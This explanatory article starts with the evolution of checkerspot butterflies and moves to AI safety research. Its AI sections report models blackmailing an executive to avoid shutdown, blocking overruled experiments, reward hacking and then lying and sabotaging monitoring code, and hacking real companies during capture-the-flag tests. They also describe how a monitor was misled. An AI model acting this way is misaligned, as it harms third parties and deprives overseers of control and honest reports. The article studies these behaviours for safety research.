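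Bad weather then hit the clearings in three separate years, and a June frost in 1992 temporarily wiped out the butterflies there. Those on lousewort in the neighbouring forest were unharmed, and the butterflies' preference across the area began to shift back towards lousewort. By 2002, the butterflies had abandoned the clearings, but the population on lousewort survived.

The butterflies in the clearings had adapted less completely than those at Schneider's Meadow. Females still preferred ageing plants, and this habit became much more harmful as the clearings matured and the plants no longer lived as long. In the mid-1980s, about 12 percent of egg clutches failed because the plant died too soon. In an experiment in 2002 and 2003, 61 percent of the groups of eggs laid by local females on this plant failed for that reason. Butterflies brought from a population long adapted to the plant chose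 younger plants, and their young survived better than those of local butterflies on either plant.

The clearing populations at Rabbit Meadow died out partly because they adapted too slowly, while the population at Schneider's Meadow died out after adapting quickly. Singer and Parmesan conclude from the two cases that the ability to keep evolving matters more for survival than adaptation to any one food plant. The unlogged forest at Rabbit Meadow helped preserve that ability, because lousewort remained the better choice in the forest. Schneider's Meadow had no comparable refuge where selection consistently favoured the native plant.

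A population can also come to depend on plantain without losing its other preferences. Taylor's checkerspot, an endangered subspecies of the same butterfly, lives in the Pacific Northwest. Haan, Bowers and Bakker (2021), in *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly*, studied a Washington population that relied almost entirely on plantain when biologists discovered it in 2003. When the researchers offered 29 captive-bred females plantain and two native paintbrushes, the females laid 44 percent of their eggs on plantain and the rest on the paintbrushes. Caterpillars could develop on all three plants.

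This population may have switched too recently to have lost its old preferences. Haan and colleagues also found no sign that it faced the trade-off that had favoured the switch in Nevada, between laying more eggs and keeping the young from starving.

But flexible preferences help only if the alternatives are available at the right time. Severns and Guzman-Martinez (2021) report in *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions* that six of the eight remaining populations of Taylor's checkerspot depend on plantain. A European plant disease that arrived in the mid-2000s kills plantain leaves in winter, when the caterpillars are feeding. Where the disease is severe, the caterpillars have too little plantain for about six weeks. Blue-eyed Mary is the only native food plant that could fill the gap, but it is rare where these butterflies live and may sprout too late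 in Oregon.

### Recolonisation from outside

The dense grass at Schneider's Meadow thinned in 2008 as the nutrients left over from ranching ran out. Most plantains were in full sun again, and checkerspots could have lived on either plant, but no butterflies were left. About two bad seasons had been enough to eliminate them from the meadow for several years.

Singer and Parmesan returned in 2014 expecting to confirm the extinction. They found nine caterpillar webs, all on blue-eyed Mary. In the essay *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer recalls that they were horrified at first, because the discovery seemed to spoil their story.

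The newcomers probably came from a population that had never switched to plantain. The nearest known population of the subspecies was 37.7 kilometres away, and a study of another subspecies found that it had spread at most 4.5 kilometres in ten years. Singer and Parmesan think a wildfire in September 2012 may explain the unusual journey. The fire made blue-eyed Mary grow larger and live longer at the distant site, and checkerspot numbers there boomed.

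The original population had not corrected its own mistake. It had almost certainly died out, and the new butterflies arrived with much the same preference as its ancestors. Plantain still grew in the meadow, so the cycle could begin again.

The Last Word on Nothing's *Butterflies can adapt to a humanized world* is more optimistic and questions why Singer and Parmesan stressed the trap, since the butterflies adapted quickly and later returned. Singer and Parmesan agree that this trap does not threaten the whole species, which varies widely from place to place and evolves fast. But the return depended on another population surviving within reach, and the subspecies is known from only four sites. In a University of Plymouth statement, Singer warns that whole species could die out if people changed how they use land across wide areas at the same time.

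People may be able to prevent some of these losses by changing land use less abruptly. In the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, Parmesan suggests that American conservationists may need to maintain traditional practices, including cattle ranching, where wildlife has come to depend on them. In Britain, conservationists reintroduced the large blue butterfly, but they had to restore grazing for it to survive.

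## Blackmail by AI agents in simulated offices, and the retraining that followed

AI developers can look for a harmful tendency before it does damage by putting a model in a simulated situation and watching what it does. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a test in which the model controlled an email account at a fictional company. When the model read that it was about to be replaced, it often tried to blackmail the person responsible. After Anthropic changed its training, later Claude models almost never attempted blackmail in the same kind of test.

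### The simulated office

Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, on 20 June 2025. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an AI assistant that could read all of a company's email and send messages without approval. Nobody told the models to threaten anyone, but the emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon.

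In the main version, the researchers also told the model to serve American interests, and the emails showed the company moving away from that goal. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities. A third version tested for a different kind of harm. The model was not going to be replaced, but its goal still conflicted with the company's plans, and a supposed rival firm asked it for confidential defence blueprints. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows 11 of the 16 models.

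| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
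| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, though one model leaked a document in a single run. Access to email made blackmail possible but was not enough to cause it.

It is debatable whether the test revealed goals of the models' own. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle only when it had an assigned goal to protect, so its behaviour may have been an extreme way of following instructions. Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86 percent of the runs where it had no assigned goal, which looks more like a tendency of its own to avoid replacement. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a drive for self-preservation, from faulty reasoning that the company needed the model, or from suspicion of what the emails said.

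Direct instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent. An instruction not to disclose confidential information cut leaks from 96 to 75 percent in a version with both a threat and a goal conflict. Leak rates also depended heavily on the assigned goal. With a goal conflict but no threat, Opus 4 leaked documents in 84 percent of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in 2 percent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

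### Whether the scenario was too contrived

The obvious objection is that the researchers had left the models almost no alternative to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more often.

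Anthropic acknowledged that real jobs usually offer more choices, and that placing the affair so close to the shutdown may have nudged the models into using it by making it seem like something they were expected to use. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no real cases. Its main claim was that models could behave this way and that safety training did not reliably prevent it.

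Anthropic also replied that more realistic tests might find more blackmail. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

This is suggestive, but the researchers could not control what the model concluded, and its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Opus 4 said the situation was real in only about a fifth of the runs. The figures imply that it blackmailed Kyle in at most 30 percent of all 500 runs, far less often than when nobody raised the question. Merely mentioning a possible test seems to have greatly changed its behaviour.

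### Why earlier safety training had not prevented it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic investigated whether Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded this sort of conduct or had failed to cover it. They concluded that the second explanation was largely right. Almost all the safety training had consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. This had worked well enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare the model to act on its own with access to email.

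Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model relied on what it had learned from its initial training on large amounts of text. That text includes plenty of science fiction about disobedient machines, and the model may have treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story. As evidence, they point out that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further safety training also reduced the misbehaviour, which would be surprising if safety training had caused it.

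If this is correct, the model was playing a role rather than pursuing a settled aim. The Next Web (2026) objects that the distinction makes little difference, since the behaviour does the same harm either way. But the distinction may matter a good deal for retraining, because a model that picked up a role from stories might learn a better one from other stories.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

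Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of further training on Sonnet 4 and measured the results with three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a person for crimes. Before this training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average.

The researchers first generated thousands of temptations very similar to those in the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model had behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

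They then had the model write its responses under extra instructions, for example to be open and to think carefully about its role, and removed these instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the responses. The model in these examples still resisted the temptation, but it now usually discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

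In a third set of examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the model gave advice. Claude then revised the advice to fit its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

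| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting similar temptations, with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

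Kutasov and colleagues give the last figure as zero in their summary, but their detailed comparisons imply about 1 percent. When they left out the step in which Claude revised its advice, the rate was 19 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the reasoning, and little from the subject matter alone.

The researchers also used a broader automated assessment, in which another AI model puts the tested model through many different scenarios, to see whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations. Training on temptations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment. The model trained on advice did best overall, although its training looked the least like the tests. The larger set of temptations also included reasons, so reasons alone do not seem to guarantee that good behaviour spreads. It probably also matters that the training material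 is not tied to one kind of situation.

Training on material even less like the tests also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, few of which had anything to do with blackmail, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These models started from an earlier stage of training, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

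Another experiment addressed the missing affordances more directly. The researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, although the model never needed to use the tools. When trained on these conversations, the model improved somewhat faster in the tests.

Kimberley quolls mostly lost their learned aversion within 120 days, and these improvements might also fade. In an experiment with a smaller model, versions that started out better behaved than others remained so through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores. But that round was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it was a fairly gentle test. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if later training encouraged it.

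### How long the correction took

Anthropic released its first corrected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, about four months after it reported the blackmail. By comparison, a generation takes a year for an Edith's checkerspot and about three years for a black snake. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of these tests.

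Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October, were the only released models that Anthropic trained on temptations resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 behaved almost perfectly in situations like the tests but misbehaved much more often than later models in very different ones. Anthropic began using the broader methods with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that it misbehaved over 60 percent less than Opus 4.1 on a broad automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the new methods and partly to other changes in training.

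The most recent blackmail result is from May 2026, when Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the test. That September, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The reason was incidents in cybersecurity tests, some of which had reached real computer systems. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from the next models was still low.

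The four months are counted from the discovery, but the tendency was older. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, blackmailed Kyle in 51 of 100 runs when researchers tested it, so the tendency had gone unnoticed for more than a year. As far as anyone knows, it harmed nobody in that time. Sonnet 4.5 was a new model, not a repaired version of Opus 4, so people who kept using Opus 4 still had the uncorrected model.

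### What a result of zero cannot show

A large number of test runs is less reassuring if the runs are all alike. Anthropic's tests, described in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, were many variants of three basic scenarios. The model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Anthropic did not trust the full results and withheld them. The company did report a "handful" of bad results, possibly due to misunderstandings, so its later claim of a perfect score may apply only to the blackmail scenario.

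Researchers tried to measure how much this recognition mattered in Sonnet 4.5. They gave it 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, similar to those in its training. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80 percent of the scenarios it said that it might be in a test. The researchers then suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that they associated with fiction, fakery or testing. The model mentioned tests less often, and suppressing some of these patterns raised its rate of misbehaviour, to at most 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing random patterns had no such effect.

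Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the same scenarios, so in the worst case, recognising the test could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on material like its training. On a test of research sabotage, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was more than 40 percent. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. Much of the improvement therefore seems real, although the suppressed patterns may also have affected the model's ethical reasoning, which would make the rates harder to interpret.

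Anthropic later found that parts of its training had accidentally encouraged models to talk about being tested, and removed those parts before training Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Haiku 4.5 did, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes awareness of testing as significant and not always put into words. The blackmail scenario has also been public since June 2025. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished their initial training by then, but later models may have been trained on text about it.

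New scenarios can avoid some of these problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where they had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The five Claude models tested, all newer than Haiku 4.5, never interfered secretly, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

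Lynch and colleagues were searching for situations that would produce bad behaviour, and they adjusted this one using Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, so the results don't estimate how often such behaviour happens in real laboratories. The results do show that models with a perfect blackmail score may still override the people they work for. Suspecting a test did not seem to make Gemini behave better. It interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suggested it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

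## Coding models that learned to cheat, and what safety training left in place

Claude Opus 4 probably blackmailed people in tests because its safety training had not covered that kind of work. Training can also teach bad behaviour directly, by rewarding it. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that sorts a list, runs some tests on the program, and rewards the model if the computer reports success. The model can get the reward by writing a program that sorts, or by writing one that quits before the tests start and reports success anyway. On a hard problem, the shortcut may be much easier. Scoring well on a training task by exploiting how it is graded, instead of doing what was asked, is called reward hacking.

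In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to lie and to sabotage other work. Safety training then fixed its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent.

### What came with the cheating

The researchers started with a model that had completed only its initial training on text. They told it about a few cheats, either in its instructions or through invented articles added to its training text. One cheat was to quit before the tests ran, and another was to return an object that the computer treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Claude's development.

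When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on every test of wider misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to* reports that this misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitoring, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. Evoke Security (2025) reports that the model hid its real intentions in 50 percent of responses, and that 12 percent of the time it weakened code meant to detect misbehaviour.

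The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes what happened when a user asked the model about its goals. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. In another test, hackers offered to free the model if it built them a way into a customer's system. It declined, but CyberScoop reports that it did so because the risk of getting caught seemed too high, a reason that a test of its actions alone would not have revealed.

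### Why safety training worked mainly in conversation

Anthropic then tried a standard correction, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. The training prompts resembled ordinary chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but when the model worked as an agent, 70 percent of it remained on the agent test with the worst result, and less on average.

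A model that behaves well only in conversation scores the same on a set of conversations as one that behaves well everywhere, so the scores give no advantage to the better model. Similarly, experience with native plants may keep selection from acting on a butterfly's liking for pennycress. Good behaviour may still spread beyond the training examples, as it did when Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 on ethical advice. But this model had learned to cheat while writing code, which is more like agent work than conversation, so the chats probably left out the situations that mattered most.

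### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three remedies, and all of them worked, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The most obvious is to prevent the cheating, because a model cannot learn a shortcut that never earns a reward, but it is hard to block every exploit. Developers can also add more varied tasks to the safety training, though they have to think of the right ones.

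The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, then leave that permission out when people use the model. In a later experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used the wording "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Anthropic's model kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude.

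The usual explanation is that a model learns from its initial training text that cheating goes with other kinds of dishonesty. Rewarding it for cheating against instructions then strengthens a general tendency to act like a dishonest character. When the instructions allow cheating, an honest and obedient assistant might do the same thing, so the reward strengthens dishonesty less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt works better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. This fits the explanation, since the prompt then accounts for more of the behaviour and training has less to change.

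Inoculation has to be in place while the model is learning to cheat, so it can't repair the damage afterward. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. After this training, the model's answers endorsed reward hacking and defended it in debate. But once models trained on the documents had learned to cheat, their misalignment scores ran from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad character that they were supposed to break.

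*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more success with a different form of advance inoculation. The method lowered the rate of bad answers from 0.49 to 0.21 in models later trained on risky advice, although inoculation prompting did better on that kind of advice.

An inoculation prompt can also become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to contain. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked its name in the same format as the 90 answers. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time they were given that instruction and almost never without it. Some called themselves Hitler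 even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

Anthropic's version is probably less prone to this, because its model trained on its own attempts, with written reasoning, and because cheating on a coding test is a milder fault than imitating Hitler. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's responses, compared with 11.6 percent after training on its own.

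### Other models that learned to cheat

Independent researchers have had mixed results in reproducing the wider misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report training several models whose weights are public. Most learned to cheat, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. Two runs of one small model framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of trials, while the rates of most other misbehaviour in those runs were below 10 percent. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, though misbehaviour in that experiment was too rare to show much either way.

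Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehaviour beyond cheating in two open models, one of which often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Even telling the models that cheating was evil did not cause wider misbehaviour. They suggest that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character, perhaps because the training tasks called for many different cheats, or because nobody had first given the models documents about reward hacking. The training may also have been too weak. Both models could become broadly misaligned, and did so when trained on written examples of bad behaviour.

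Jose and Stastny did reproduce the main effect in a model from Meta. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but inoculation prompting kept it close to its level in models that had never learned to cheat. The remedy has some independent support, but how far cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the model and the training.

Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 kinds of task that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the starting model never did. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. It behaved well when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.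 Ordinary safety tests mostly missed the problem. To reveal it, a developer would have needed a test with a visible score and a harmful way to raise it.

This tendency may also occur in models that researchers did not deliberately train to cheat. OpenAI reports that several leading models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward.

### A few hundred harmless examples

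Other experiments suggest that broad misbehaviour can be corrected with little retraining. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then tried to reverse the misalignment.

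Training on about 120 examples of correct code reduced malicious answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous answer. Training on a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent, even though the original fault was unrelated to health. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level after further training.

Wang and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to unpleasant characters, such as villains in fiction. Training on bad code strengthened these patterns, and suppressing them reduced the bad behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. If insecure code mainly strengthens a character the model had already learned in its initial training, a little good data may be enough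 to weaken it again.

The results from Anthropic and OpenAI do not directly conflict, because Wang and colleagues measured malicious answers to questions, and Anthropic's training also worked on chat-like tests. In the OpenAI study, the model retrained on health advice stopped giving most of its malicious answers, but was more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on correct code. Anthropic found a similar but larger gap.

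The two faults may also differ in how deeply they were learned. GPT-4o had copied bad examples during a short round of training, while Anthropic's model had discovered for itself that cheating was rewarded. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no malicious answers on their main test but became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. They had applied their correction, which needed little training, to the insecure-code model, and they caution that it may not work on every kind of misalignment.

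Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden effects of the insecure code on GPT-4o. They asked it ordinary questions, then repeated them with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code.

| Training of GPT-4o | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers inside code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with harmless chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with harmless chats | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
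| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing harmless chats into the bad data kept the problem from showing up on ordinary questions but did not remove it. Training on harmless data afterwards removed nearly all of it, even when the coding cue was present, which supports the view that this fault is shallow. But the researchers knew which cue to test because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who does not know what went wrong in training may never think to test the right one.

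The choice of corrective data also matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a version of Llama 3.1 with a common set of examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model's score for unsafe behaviour fell only from 0.74 to 0.63, and after several rounds of misaligning and repairing it settled at about 0.77. The most effective repair used the data that had caused the damage, with the good and bad answers swapped.

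### Whether the behaviour comes back

Developers often continue to train a model after correcting it, and the old behaviour may return. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small open models on bad answers, then on good ones, then on bad ones again. Both the correction and the return of the bad behaviour took only a few training steps. The longer the first round of training on bad answers had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back, even though the corrected models all started the last round with similar scores.

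Huang and colleagues derive a formula that may explain this. In its simplest form it covers a single choice among possible answers:

- S is the probability that the model gives a good answer.
- a gives the share of each possible answer among the model's good answers.
- b gives the share of each possible answer among its bad answers.
- p gives the share of each possible answer in the new training data.

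A small step of training changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [a·p − b·p − S(a·a) + (1 − S)(b·b)].

The quantity b·p is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's share in b times its share in p. It is large if the new data look like the model's bad answers. The part a·p − b·p is therefore the pull of the new data. The rest of the expression pushes against the answers the model already gives most often, and more strongly if those answers are all alike.

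Correction can make bad answers rare without changing what kind they are. For example, suppose two models each give bad answers 1 percent of the time. One has never been misaligned, and its bad answers are spread evenly over 100 kinds. The other has been misaligned and corrected, and its bad answers are all of one kind. If the new data consist entirely of that kind, b·p is 0.01 for the model that was never misaligned and 1 for the corrected one. The two models would get the same score on a test of behaviour, but the data pull the corrected model towards bad answers 100 times as strongly.

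Nobody has measured these quantities directly in a large model. Huang and colleagues checked only that small models behaved roughly as the formula predicts. They also found that safety training can wear off when a model later trains on harmless data. It wore off more slowly when the safety examples were varied, so they recommend using varied examples.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that seemed more lasting but depended largely on the length of the answers used in training. A misaligned model recovered after 40 examples of good financial advice and stayed well behaved through a second round of bad advice. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the bad advice could misalign the model again.

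Other reports of quick recovery may need the same check. The most extensive is *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), which combined 12 ways of misaligning a model with 12 ways of retraining it. In most combinations, the retrained model gave few bad answers.

Blocking the internal patterns linked to misbehaviour may not correct a model permanently either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model during training if these patterns grow stronger. It worked for one pass through the harmful data. With more passes, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even under a strong penalty, apparently because the model had developed another way to produce it.

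## AI agents that entered real computer systems during tests

The models in the blackmail tests threatened fictional people, but in 2026 several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, which measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from another machine. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a mistake in test environments built by an outside company called Irregular. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block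 hacking, since these would have interfered with the test.

### What the Claude models did

Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program on PyPI, a public repository of software for programmers. The program was available for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. The model then got into one company's live database.

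In four runs of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

The test environment shut down the machine that an internal research model was targeting. The model looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into another organisation's system, but stopped after recognising the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It then entered a third party's machine, changed some settings and read one person's personal information.

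### Similar intrusions by Google's and Meta's models

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during another test run by Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. The model reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

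Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and blamed a mistake by Irregular. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it made changes to the hacked company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*.

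Faulty test environments gave models from several developers much the same opportunity to enter real systems. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, while Opus 4.7 carried on. The open connection made the intrusions possible but does not explain how far each one went. However, the tests were not identical, and the account of Gemini stopping comes from Google.

### How long the intrusions went unnoticed

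| Model | Intrusion | Developer noticed | Public disclosure | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Test environments, access and training |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | The same |
| Anthropic's internal model | Probably June | 24 July | 30 July | The same |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July | 24 July | 30 July | The same |
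| Google's Gemini | May | By July | 18 September | Not stated |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | Not stated |

Some of the dates are uncertain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents only to April. The June date is inferred from the internal model's written reasoning, which mentions June as the apparent date. Huo called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026). Because Google considered its incidents harmless, it did not announce them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

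On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which no alarm had alerted to any incidents of its own, began checking its records on 23 July and found three the next day. By the end of July it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic did not find a fourth incident until August, about seven months after it happened. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

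Closer monitoring might still have missed the worst case. Anthropic later ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor, itself an AI model, to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

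### False belief or recklessness

Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, arguably reasonably, and that the failure was mainly operational. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

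The change of view is based largely on experiments with Mythos 5. The researchers showed the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 percent as real.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious program, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. It gave up on publishing the program in every replay only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

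Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission. In replays, it took some action against the company 69 percent of the time. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

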